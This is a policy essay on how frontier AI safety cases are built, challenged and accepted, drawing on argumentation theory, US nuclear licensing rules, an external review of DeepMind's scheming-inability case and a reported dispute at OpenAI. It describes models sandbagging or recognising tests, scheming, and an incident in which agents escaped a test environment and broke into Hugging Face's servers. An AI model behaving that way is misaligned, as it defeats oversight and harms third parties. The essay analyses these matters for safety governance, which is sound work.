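# Accepting frontier AI safety cases: challengers, adjudicators and legitimacy

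## Safety cases and what it means to accept one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), it spread to other dangerous industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been adapting it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. In a safety case for such a system, the developer explains, in a form other people can check, why releasing it in a particular way will not cause unacceptable harm.

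Government institutes test frontier AI models, outside organisations review the developers' documents, employees raise concerns and independent researchers publish objections. These groups often disagree with the developer and with one another, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. This raises the questions of who is entitled to challenge a safety case, how a third party can settle a dispute, when a settled dispute should be reopened, and what makes a decision to release legitimate. The answers depend on what a safety case contains and what accepting one means.

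### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues name four components of a safety case. The objective states what counts as safe enough, often as a limit on risk. The argument breaks the top claim, that the system meets this objective, into sub-claims that together imply it. The evidence is the observable facts that support the sub-claims, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the company works. The scope is the stated context of use, including who will have access to the system, with which safeguards and for how long. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim more precisely as a true-or-false statement about some object, and an argument as the rule that links the evidence, or smaller claims, to that statement.

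The simplest kind of frontier AI safety case is an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The top claim is that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. This rests on two sub-claims. The first is that a model could cause such an event only if it had certain dangerous abilities, which experts have helped to identify. The second is that this model has none of them, which the developer supports with test results and a report from outside testers who tried to draw the abilities out. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, as well as some further training. Once the model improves beyond that margin,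 the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

A defeater is a specific doubt that breaks a step of the safety case unless it is answered. For example, a critic might object that the model may have recognised the tests and done badly on purpose. The test scores would still be genuine, but they would no longer show that the model lacks the ability. Another critic might object that the experts overlooked a dangerous ability, which would break the other sub-claim without casting doubt on the tests. Neither objection shows that the model is dangerous, but neither has to, because the method presumes a system unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer therefore has to answer the defeater.

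Critics can only challenge steps the developer has written down. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, complain that in one published template the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Their larger complaint is that frontier AI safety cases justify a release on the grounds that no problems were found in the finished model. An aircraft engineer would cite decisions made throughout design and development, and treat testing as one part of the argument. This criticism applies more to the published sketches than to the definition, since Buhl and colleagues also want developers to begin the safety case early and keep revising it after release.

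### From the developer to the decision

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and it then goes to a decision-maker. Inside a company, one team might write the case, a separate team might evaluate it, and senior management would make the decision. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision, as in the nuclear industry, where an operator needs an approved safety case before it can get a licence.

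The reviewer asks whether the sub-claims imply the top claim, whether the evidence supports the sub-claims, and whether the assumptions about use are reasonable. The reviewer should also rerun some of the tests. Outside organisations can supply evidence, advise the reviewer on a single question or review the whole document. Buhl and colleagues consider a capable review body essential because errors and confirmation bias otherwise go uncorrected. They note that an ethics board is more independent than an internal safety team but may have less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models.

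A company safety framework is a developer's standing plan for managing risk across all its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. The framework typically sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer can base a safety case on its framework, but according to Buhl and colleagues, it must then show that it followed the framework and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, which means defending the thresholds.

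A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risk from its models, and it works as a safety case when the developer argues in it that the risk is acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the AI company Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the form of a safety case where it deals with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The claim about misalignment has four sub-claims. Anthropic also lists limitations, including a defeater for its own case, the chance that models notice they are being tested more often than the company believes.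 The report differs from a textbook safety case in covering several models. Anthropic's policy also requires it to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which goes beyond asking whether a system is safe enough.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on both whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it when the company relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its own models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway. Outside reviewers comment in public but have no veto.

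The same arrangement allows the company to hold a model back. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic writes in the policy that the best system would probably instead have third parties determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

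### Believing, endorsing and acting

Accepting a safety case can mean believing its conclusion, endorsing its argument, or deciding to act on it. These three usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

A developer might argue in a safety case that its model cannot give a novice serious help in growing a dangerous virus. The argument might have ten sub-claims, all of which must hold.

Someone can believe that a model is safe without endorsing the developer's argument that it is. Suppose a virologist spends a month with a model, watches it botch routine laboratory procedures, and becomes convinced that it is harmless. The virologist then finds that the developer tested it with multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about bench work, and rejects the argument. Because the virologist has no say in the release, neither the belief nor the rejection leads to any action.

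Suppose a company's reviewer is told to check a safety case's ten sub-claims one at a time. Each seems well supported, with about a 95 per cent chance of being true, and the reviewer endorses the argument. But if the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent (0.95^10). The reviewer can therefore accept every sub-claim without believing the conclusion. Stricter instructions would close this gap, and Buhl and colleagues want developers to state their confidence in the objective as a whole as well as in each claim.

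The chief executive has not followed the technical argument and privately suspects that the testers missed something. But the review ended without objection, so company rules permit a release to fifty vetted hospitals, and the executive signs off on it. The company now acts on the safety case, though the executive neither believes its conclusion nor endorses its argument.

Real cases are less clear-cut. Buhl and colleagues allow that people could in theory have good reasons to think a system is safe without anyone being able to write them down easily, though they find this hard to imagine in practice. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, took a position partly like the virologist's when it examined Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question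 had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold, a finding that matters for what Anthropic should do next.

An AI company can also proceed without believing that the risk is acceptable. GovAI, the research centre where Buhl and colleagues wrote their paper, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic can report the risk from the industry as unacceptably high and still proceed. Unlike the executive who signs, a company that proceeds on grounds of marginal risk has changed the top claim from "the risk is acceptable" to "our going ahead adds little to the risk". The decision no longer rests on the old claim, so a critic who attacks that claim does not undermine the decision.

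"Acceptance" is best used to mean the decision to act on a safety case. Evidence determines how confident someone is that a model is harmless, but the confidence they need before releasing it also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Sixty per cent confidence might be enough for a closed trial that the company can stop within an hour, but it would be reckless for a release that nobody can reverse. A challenger can therefore dispute the argument by raising a defeater or dispute the decision by pointing to the stakes, and a good response to one challenge does not resolve the other.

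In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise concerns about decisions like the executive's signature. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its makers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated documents have weakened this evidence, since a text can now look coherent when no human has understood it. They want the decision-maker to state separately that their understanding is sufficient for the decision, and they want others to be able to challenge that statement. It covers the system, the safety argument, the decision and how the decision is framed, and for each the decision-maker must show an ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company but have not yet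 tried them on real decision-makers, so it is unclear how well the proposal would solve the problem it identifies.

### The two-party model and who it leaves out

Theories of argument usually describe an exchange between two people, a proponent who makes a claim and an opponent who asks why. The proponent must then give a reason or retract the claim, and the opponent may question the reason, bring a counter-argument or concede. What each has asserted or conceded stays on the record until they take it back. The exchange ends when the opponent concedes the original claim or the proponent gives it up. A dispute over an inability argument can follow this pattern. The developer claims that the model cannot help a novice grow a virus and, when asked why, produces test results. The opponent concedes the results but asks why a low score shows inability rather than reluctance. The developer then has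 to run tests designed to bring out the model's full ability, or fall back on a narrower claim, such as that the model's safeguards will stop it from helping.

The model suits safety cases in that it puts the burden of answering on the party that makes the claim. But it has no place for further parties, whose objections may conflict. One critic may want a lower threshold for dangerous capability while another thinks the existing one is already too strict, and a reply that satisfies the first will aggravate the second. The model also has no decision-maker. Only the opponent's concession can establish the claim, whereas a chief executive can release an AI system while every critic remains unconvinced. An adjudicator, a third party whose ruling settles the dispute for the others, would need different rules. The model also leaves out people who are affected by the decision but take no part in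 the exchange, so they cannot ask for reasons and their concession is not required.

At least six kinds of party have an interest in a frontier AI safety case:

- The developer builds the model, writes the safety case and, at Anthropic, also takes the decision.
- A government AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a state body that tests frontier models.
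- A third-party evaluator, such as METR, is a private organisation outside the developer that tests models or reviews safety claims, sometimes with access to unpublished material.
- An independent researcher works from the published documents and the released model, without privileged access.
- An employee may see much more than outsiders do; Anthropic undertakes to share its final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 staff, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.
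- The public bears much of the risk and has only the published version to read, with whatever the developer has removed from it.

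## Disputes with more than two sides

A polylogue is an argument among more than two parties who hold more than two positions. Marcin Lewiński, a philosopher, and Mark Aakhus, who studies communication, developed the idea to supplement the two-party model. *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework* (Lewiński and Aakhus, 2014) examines what analysts lose when they fit many-sided discussions into that model, and their book *Argumentation in Complex Communication* (2022) takes the criticism further. Frontier AI safety cases are likely to produce polylogues because they have many interested parties, although having many participants is not enough on its own.

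### Parties, positions and places

A dispute has as many sides as there are positions that people defend. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, defines a position as a stance on an open question, such as who should win a prize, and a party as whoever defends that position. If ten biologists all urge a developer to withhold a model, they count as one party. They become two parties if five of them would accept its release to vetted laboratories. For the same reason, Aakhus and Lewiński (2016), in *Advancing Polylogical Analysis of Large-Scale Argumentation*, treat a parliamentary debate between two parties with consistent programmes as a two-party argument, however many members speak.

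A polylogue also differs from a two-party debate before spectators, because spectators put forward no position for the debaters to answer. This is true even though each debater may be trying to win over the spectators, with no hope of persuading the other debater. Aakhus and Lewiński think analysts are too quick to reduce disputes to this form. Their example is a 1995 newspaper advertisement in which the oil company Shell defended its conduct in Nigeria after critics accused it of complicity in the death of the activist Ken Saro-Wiwa. Earlier analysts described Shell and the campaigners as opponents and the public as a neutral third party, and then merged the public with the campaigners. Aakhus and Lewiński add investors, competitors and Nigerian communities, whose positions probably differed. For example, campaigners wanted Shell to leave the country, while some Nigerians might have thought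 it just as guilty but wanted it to stay and make amends.

Whether Shell was complicit is a yes-or-no question with two sides, while what Shell should do next is an open question with many possible answers. A safety case raises both kinds. Its top claim is either true or false, so a dispute over it has two sides, but the decision to act on the case answers the open question of what to do with the model. *Practical reasoning in argumentative polylogues* (Lewiński, 2014) explains that questions about action attract several answers because people usually have more than one way to reach a goal, so anyone who recommends a course of action has to compare it with the alternatives.

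Many-sided disputes also spread across several places. *Toward Polylogical Analysis of Argumentation* (Aakhus and Lewiński, 2014) examines a news report about exploding oil trains in the United States. Residents discussed the danger in a café, while railway executives met regulators in private. After a meeting with the regulators, the oil industry's trade association promised to share test data it had treated as proprietary. Similarly, an AI developer may satisfy a government institute in a confidential meeting without answering an independent researcher's published objection.

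### Two ways of reducing a polylogue to pairs

Analysts who want to keep the two-party model can merge the parties into two camps, for and against, or split the discussion into separate two-party exchanges. Lewiński and Aakhus tried both methods on an academic committee choosing a researcher of the year, where five members defend three positions. Members A and D both disagree with C, but also with each other.

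Suppose C supports a physicist who made a brilliant discovery two years into their career, A supports a historian with thirty years of solid work, and D supports a chemist with forty years of solid work.

Merging puts A and D in one camp against the physicist. This is enough for judging whether C can answer the objections to the physicist. But the opposing camp has no candidate, so if it wins, the committee still does not know whom to choose. Merging also makes A and D look like allies when each is trying to defeat the other.

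Splitting the dispute into three exchanges preserves every disagreement but loses the effect of one exchange on another. A may defeat C by arguing that the prize should reward long service. But the chemist beats the historian by that standard, so if A's argument succeeds, the prize goes to D. Lewiński illustrates the same problem with three people choosing a flight for €800. The first has found a 16-hour journey, and the second beats it with 14 hours. The third then offers 12 hours, and the second can hardly object after arguing that the faster flight is better. An analyst who looked only at the first two travellers would call the second the winner.

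### A safety case with four positions

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer wants to release a model to anyone with an account. Its safety case relies on a test in which the model solved 30 per cent of a set of practical virology problems. The developer's threshold for concern is 50 per cent. Four parties interpret this result differently:

| Party | What to do | What the score shows |
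|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release the model to everyone | The model is well below the threshold |
| Government institute | Release it to vetted laboratories, with filters on virology questions | The model could help a trained person, though not a novice |
| Independent researcher | Withhold it | The threshold is too high, and 30 per cent is already dangerous |
| Third-party evaluator | Test again, because the evidence cannot settle the question | Very little, because the model seemed to recognise the test |

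An analyst who merges these parties into two camps must first choose a question, and that choice determines who is in the majority. If the question is whether to release the model to everyone, the other three parties oppose the developer. If it is whether anyone outside the company should have the model now, the developer and the institute disagree with the researcher and the evaluator. If it is whether the score is trustworthy, the evaluator disagrees with the other three, because they base their conclusions on it. A newspaper could accurately report that three of the four parties oppose the planned release without telling its readers that only one of the three considers the model too dangerous for anyone to use.

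Splitting the dispute into six two-party exchanges hides contradictions between them. The institute wants filters, and the developer replies that they would inconvenience doctors and stop hardly anyone, because skilled users get round them. The researcher wants the developer to withhold the model, and the developer replies that it can always switch filters on if trouble appears. Either reply might be accepted in a private conversation, but together they imply that filters are both useless and a sufficient safeguard. Lewiński points out in *Monologue, dilogue or polylogue* (2011) that the standard two-party theories don't require a speaker to be consistent across separate discussions with different opponents. In a public dispute, where everyone can hear every answer, people reasonably expect consistency.

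The six results may not produce an overall verdict either. Lewiński imagines a government defending its budget against a left-wing party that wants fewer spending cuts and a right-wing party that wants more. The left defeats the government in argument, the government defeats the right, and the right defeats the left. Something similar could happen with the virology model. The institute might defeat the developer, who cannot explain why the general public needs detailed help with virology. The developer might defeat the researcher, who cannot say what withholding the model would prevent when similar ones are free to download. The researcher might defeat the institute, which cannot say how vetting would stop a malicious employee at an approved laboratory. The dispute as a whole would then have no winner, even though each exchange had one. The same problem can arise when reviewers vote.

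### The party that keeps the question open

The evaluator is the hardest of the four to assign to a side. In *Argumentative Discussion*, Lewiński (2019) holds that doubt is not a separate standpoint. Someone who answers "I'm not sure" has nothing to defend, so a yes-or-no question still has only two sides when a doubter joins.

The French linguist Christian Plantin gives doubt a larger part. His model of argument has three roles, which are a proponent, an opponent and a third party. The proponent and the opponent each defend an answer, while the third party takes charge of the question. The third party agrees with neither side, which keeps the question open and gives them a reason to go on arguing. A person can change roles, for example by beginning as the third party and later taking a side. An adjudicator also stands between the two sides, but has to settle the question.

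The evaluator takes Plantin's third role when it asks whether the score reflects the model's inability or its reluctance. It goes beyond that role when it asserts that no one can tell the two apart from the existing evidence, because it then has a position to defend. The developer could dispute this, for instance by showing that the model did no better in the runs where it gave no sign of recognising the test.

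It still does not fully settle what to do, since the model will be either available or unavailable during the new tests. Given the presumption that a system is unsafe, the evaluator's position has the same effect as the researcher's for now. But if the model then scored 30 per cent on a test it could not recognise, the evaluator would have no further objection, while the researcher would still think the score too high.

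### False dilemmas and collateral straw men

Lewiński argues that theorists can properly explain two faults in argument only if they look beyond a pair of speakers.

A person who poses a false dilemma presents two positions as the only ones available. Two positions are contradictory if exactly one must be right, and contrary if they cannot both be right but could both be wrong. A false dilemma treats contrary positions as contradictory. Lewiński's example is the Egyptian presential election of 2012. Morsi, the Muslim Brotherhood's candidate, and Shafiq, a former official of the old regime, each argued as if rejecting one meant choosing the other. A third candidate, Sabahy, opposed both the old regime and Islamist rule. Logicians can explain that the premise "Morsi or Shafiq" is incomplete, although the reasoning from it is valid. Lewiński thinks the deeper fault is that the two speakers keep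 a third party's position out of the discussion.

The developer of the virology model would commit this fault by arguing that its only choices are to release the model to everyone or deny it to every hospital, which leaves out the institute's proposal. The researcher would commit it by arguing that the model must be dangerous because the developer has not shown it to be safe. The evaluator rejects both conclusions. A reviewer may still ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether a safety case meets its stated objective, as long as nobody mistakes a "no" for a decision against every form of release.

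Lewiński had not yet offered a general model of how a polylogue should go in 2013, but he and Aakhus propose a standard in the chapter *Normative Evaluation of Polylogues* of their book. Under this standard, anyone who argues for a position must show that it is better than its rivals, and a discussion is good when the participants have properly explored all the relevant alternatives. In a review of the book, Aikin and Grosu (2025) raise two difficulties. First, a critic could weaken any argument by inventing a far-fetched alternative. For example, Marjorie wakes at two in the morning, sees Colin brushing his teeth and concludes that he came home late, but the next day Colin suggests that she dreamed it. Second, defeating bad alternatives does not make a position good. Someone who can rule out New York, Amsterdam and São Paulo as the capital of Yukon has little positive reason to choose Whitehorse,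 unless they also have grounds for thinking that the right answer is on the list.

Both difficulties affect safety cases. If critics could block a release with any conceivable story about hidden abilities, no developer could complete a safety case, so somebody has to judge which alternatives are relevant. Even if restricted release is better than the other three options, its risk may still exceed the limit that the developer set as its objective. Comparing the options helps a decision-maker choose among them, but the developer must still argue that the chosen one is safe enough.

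The other fault is the collateral straw man, in which a speaker reports a position accurately but attributes it to the wrong opponent. An ordinary straw man instead distorts the opponent's own position to make it easier to refute. Lewiński made up an exchange in which Shafiq accuses Sabahy of contradicting himself about Islamic rule, although the earlier of the two statements was Morsi's. Shafiq can confuse Sabahy with Morsi because both want to remove the old regime.

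The developer could do the same to the evaluator by replying, "You complain that 30 per cent is too high, yet you also say the score means nothing." Only the researcher made that complaint. An analyst who had merged the critics into one camp would think the contradiction was real, because that camp made both statements. An analyst who had split the dispute into pairs would notice that the evaluator never made the complaint, but not where it came from or why the accusation of contradiction sounded plausible.

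A developer can easily make a related mistake when it groups objections by topic in a written response. Suppose that, under "concerns about the virology test", it cites a panel of virologists in support of the 50 per cent threshold and declares the concerns resolved. This answers the researcher but not the evaluator, who objected that the model may have recognised the test. That objection would still be a defeater even if the threshold were perfect. A developer can guard against this by recording who raised each objection and asking them whether the reply addresses it.

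### Can every polylogue be rebuilt from pairs?

Some theorists believe the two-party model can account for all this. Van Rees, quoted by Lewiński, holds that analysts can fruitfully view a multi-party discussion as a number of two-party exchanges. Walton accepts that a group may consider many proposals but maintains that the argument on any given point has just two sides. The approach has had successes, such as Feteris's analysis of court proceedings as two simultaneous discussions, one between the prosecution and the judge and one between the defence and the judge.

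Walton is right about individual points. For example, the evaluator and the developer can argue between themselves about whether the model recognised the test often enough to spoil the score. Aakhus and Lewiński agree that a two-party analysis might be enough to assess a single argument. A reviewer can therefore examine most defeaters one at a time, as exchanges between a challenger and the developer.

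The whole dispute is harder to rebuild in this way. Lewiński replies that criminal trials are a special case, because the court asks a yes-or-no question about guilt and its procedure encourages the division into pairs. In other disputes, putting all the opponents into one discussion merges them into a single opponent, while giving each a separate discussion, with its own starting points, leaves no basis for requiring the developer's answers to be consistent with each other. The pairs would probably reproduce the original dispute if the analyst added rules that let every party hear every argument, carried each speaker's commitments from one exchange to the next, and turned the six results into one decision. But that would hardly vindicate the two-party model, because the added rules restore the connections that splitting removed.

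In the budget debate, the government needs only the right's votes, so it answers only the right, which abstains, and the budget passes. Lewiński finds it paradoxical that the government's argument is reasonable as a reply to the right but evasive as a reply to the left. Blair objects that there is no paradox, because the government may simply have chosen to argue with the right, which leaves the left as an onlooker.

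By the same reasoning, a developer could answer the institute, whose approval it wants, and treat the researcher and the evaluator as onlookers. That might accurately describe whom the developer chose to address, but it would not show that the developer was entitled to ignore the other two. Lewiński's rule that all parties should be free to advance their positions lets the researcher object, but it does not specify who, if anyone, has to reply.

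## Who is entitled to challenge a safety case

Being free to object to a safety case does not oblige anyone to listen. Standing does, because it is the entitlement to have a challenge received and answered. People who disagree about standing often have different entitlements in mind, so it helps to separate four rights:

- The right to object lets someone put a challenge to whoever is responsible for the safety case, without suffering for it.
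- The right to see the evidence gives them the test results, assumptions and other material they need to check a claim.
- The right to receive a reply obliges the developer to respond to the substance of the objection.
- The right to force a decision obliges somebody with authority to rule on the objection. This is not a veto, since the challenger may lose.

A person can have one of these rights without the others. A contractor may see unpublished test results under an agreement that forbids criticism, while a journalist who is free to criticise may not see any results. Strictly, standing means the right to object and the right to receive a reply. But a challenger who cannot see the evidence may have nothing precise to object to, and if nobody has to rule on the objection, the developer can reply that it disagrees and carry on.

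### Four grounds for standing

The most familiar ground for challenging a safety case is exposure to the risk. People are entitled to question a decision that puts them in serious danger, and releasing a frontier model may do that to the public, so the public is entitled to question the release. A critic might reply that exposure entitles people only to protection, which others can provide. Airline passengers do not examine an aircraft's safety case, and few feel wronged, because a regulator does it for them. This works only where a capable regulator exists. Another objection is that a model that could help cause a pandemic endangers everyone, and no developer can correspond with eight billion people. But the developer can answer each distinct objection once, in public, however many people raise it.

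Virologists and safety engineers can find errors in a safety case that other people would miss, so developers should hear them. But if the only purpose of a challenge is to find errors, experts' competence gives a decision-maker a reason to consult them without giving them a right to challenge the case. A developer that ignores an outside expert mainly lets down the people at risk, not the expert. It is also hard to establish who the experts are, because frontier AI safety is a young field and many of its specialists work for developers. A developer that decides who is qualified can choose lenient critics.

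A government institute can claim the right to challenge a safety case on the public's behalf because it answers to the public. But a public mandate guarantees neither skill nor independence, since governments also want their industries to succeed. For example, a 2025 executive order directed the US nuclear regulator to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. The institute also answers to one country's voters, so it does not represent people elsewhere whom a model on the internet may endanger.

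Anyone who knows of a fact that would defeat a safety case should be able to raise it. That includes employees, who may know of facts that nobody outside the company does, such as a failed test that the developer left out. Employers can reply that their staff have agreed to keep secrets, sometimes for good reason, because a description of how a model evaded its safeguards might help someone else bypass them. This justifies limits on where employees take an objection, but hardly justifies stopping them from raising it at all. An employee may also know about the failed test without knowing that another team later fixed the problem, so somebody has to investigate the claim before relying on it.

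These grounds support different rights. Exposure to the risk is a good reason to give challengers a reply, but a poor reason to give them dangerous technical details. Competence is a good reason to give them access to the evidence, because experts can use it. A public mandate is the most natural basis for forcing a decision. Employees often have the evidence already and mainly need a safe way to object.

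### The American nuclear rule

US nuclear licensing has a detailed procedure for deciding who may challenge a safety claim. An outsider who wants the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold a hearing on a reactor license application must normally pass two tests, one about the person and one about the objection. Both are in the NRC's regulations at 10 CFR 2.309, which eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* (2026) reproduces as it stood in July.

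Under NRC rules, a petitioner must have an interest that the proceeding may affect in order to have standing. The petition must describe this interest, which may be property, money or something else, and explain how the NRC's decision could affect it. A state, local government or federally recognised tribe does not need to show standing if the reactor is within its boundaries.

The petitioner also needs at least one admissible contention, a specific point of law or fact for the hearing to resolve. In most proceedings, the petitioner must do the following for each contention:

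- state the issue and briefly explain the basis for raising it;
- show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding and is material to a finding the NRC must make;
- give the supporting facts or expert opinions, with references;
- identify the passages of the application in dispute, or the required information that is missing, and give reasons.

A contention is much like a defeater. In the earlier example of the virology model, "this model is too dangerous" would fail the test for a contention. The evaluator's objection would have a better chance if it cited transcripts in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

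The procedure provides all four rights to some degree. Petitioners can read the public application, and the NRC can set up a procedure for them to request sensitive material they need to prepare a petition. The applicant and the NRC's staff have 25 days to answer, and the petitioner usually has another seven days to reply. A presiding officer, often a board of independent legal and technical experts, then has 45 days to rule on the petition or announce a later date. If the board admits a contention, the parties can present evidence on it and the board decides the dispute.

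The filter excludes several kinds of challenger. Local residents who fear a reactor may have an affected interest but no admissible contention. An engineer across the country who has found a serious mistake may lack an affected interest. Someone who opposes nuclear power in general will probably raise issues outside the scope of the proceeding. Late challengers must show that they acted promptly on information that is new and materially different.

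The rule made a small exception for people like the engineer. If another petitioner had already secured a hearing, the presiding officer could admit someone without standing, partly because they would help develop a sound record. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), published in March, proposed abolishing this exception. The agency had found only two cases since 2004 in which a board applied it. In one, the petitioner had standing anyway, and in the other, the Commission overturned the board's decision.

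The filter can keep out correct objections. A crack in a reactor vessel is just as dangerous if the person who points it out lives a thousand miles away. Under the March proposal, the presiding officer would not consider the contentions of anybody who failed to show standing. The filter also demands a great deal of work from people who may have neither lawyers nor engineers. The NRC acknowledges that its hearings require substantial legal knowledge, and proposed that organisations appear only through an attorney. A residents' association could no longer send its chair, though individuals could still represent themselves.

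The NRC defends its strict requirements on grounds of time and cost. In its experience, representatives without legal training have often misunderstood the procedure and made arguments that a hearing cannot address. It expects petitioners to study the public documents and set out their claims and support at the start, so that hearings can concentrate on real disputes. Another defence is that the agency must evaluate safety whether or not anyone asks for a hearing, so turning a petitioner away does not end the scrutiny. This is probably the best argument for these requirements, but an AI developer that both assesses its own model and makes the final decision could not use it.

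Deadlines can also exclude people. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the NRC's March proposal left the tests for standing and contentions materially unchanged but significantly altered the timetable. For most licensing cases, the proposal cut the time for requesting a hearing from 60 days to 30. The NRC announced its final rule in October. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), the agency aims to finish most contested cases in about a year, and hearings will start soon after a contention is admitted instead of waiting for the staff's technical review.

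For frontier AI, it would be more useful to test the objection than the person making it, because a broad test of affected interest would admit everyone and a requirement for some special stake would exclude nearly everyone. A contention test would sort objections by content, but it only works if challengers have a detailed document to cite. If a developer published a two-page summary and then demanded precise contentions, only insiders could challenge it. Letting challengers object to missing information, as the nuclear rule does, would help.

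### Outsiders with a published document

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing misaligned aims. Six outsiders each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing it, or roughly four person-months in total. They describe the work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

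DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation. According to DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The reviewers challenged the first branch with two counter-examples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither required stealth. Both count against DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but both were accidents, so DeepMind could limit the claim to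 deliberate harm. The Knight Capital example is also weaker because the loss fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, which they set because DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case.

Their criticism of DeepMind's evidence for the same claim is harder to answer. DeepMind labelled this evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy between AI systems and human employees.

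To assess the second branch, Barrett and colleagues asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in actual use. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness.

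They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment:

- Tests of behaviour cannot establish the absence of dangerous abilities with enough confidence, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model deliberately did badly.
- Human oversight may be weaker than DeepMind assumed, because AI systems can produce more than people can check, and people get tired or trust the output too readily.
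- Testing a product is not enough at this level of risk without evidence about how the company develops and manages it.

Some of the six reviewers had never worked on a safety case before, so their review is a reason not to judge challengers by credentials alone. It also shows how much harder it is for outsiders to assess a safety case without access to the evidence. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" might extend to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They judged the safety case by the standards for deployment without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research, so some of their criticisms may be too harsh.

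With closer contact with DeepMind, of the kind METR has had with Anthropic, Barrett and colleagues could have rejected DeepMind's safety case early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their time reconstructing it. They recommend that developers give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence. They also worry that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases, since DeepMind could have avoided this review by publishing nothing.

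### Employees who talk to an evaluator

Employees are more likely to have the evidence, but they may not be free to share it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had done.

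Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also fear that how OpenAI has communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

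These accounts could both be true. An employee can break a confidentiality policy while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders cannot tell whether either happened here.

The same problem would arise in a safety case, although this dispute was not over a particular one. If employees have to guess what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will say very little, and the evaluator may never learn of a defeater. A company can reduce the guesswork by agreeing in advance which staff may speak to the evaluator, what they may share and who decides when the answer is unclear. It would help if the person deciding did not report to the team whose work is under review. Legal rights to complain may give employees another route, but the company would still need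 clear internal rules.

### A coalition with an open statement

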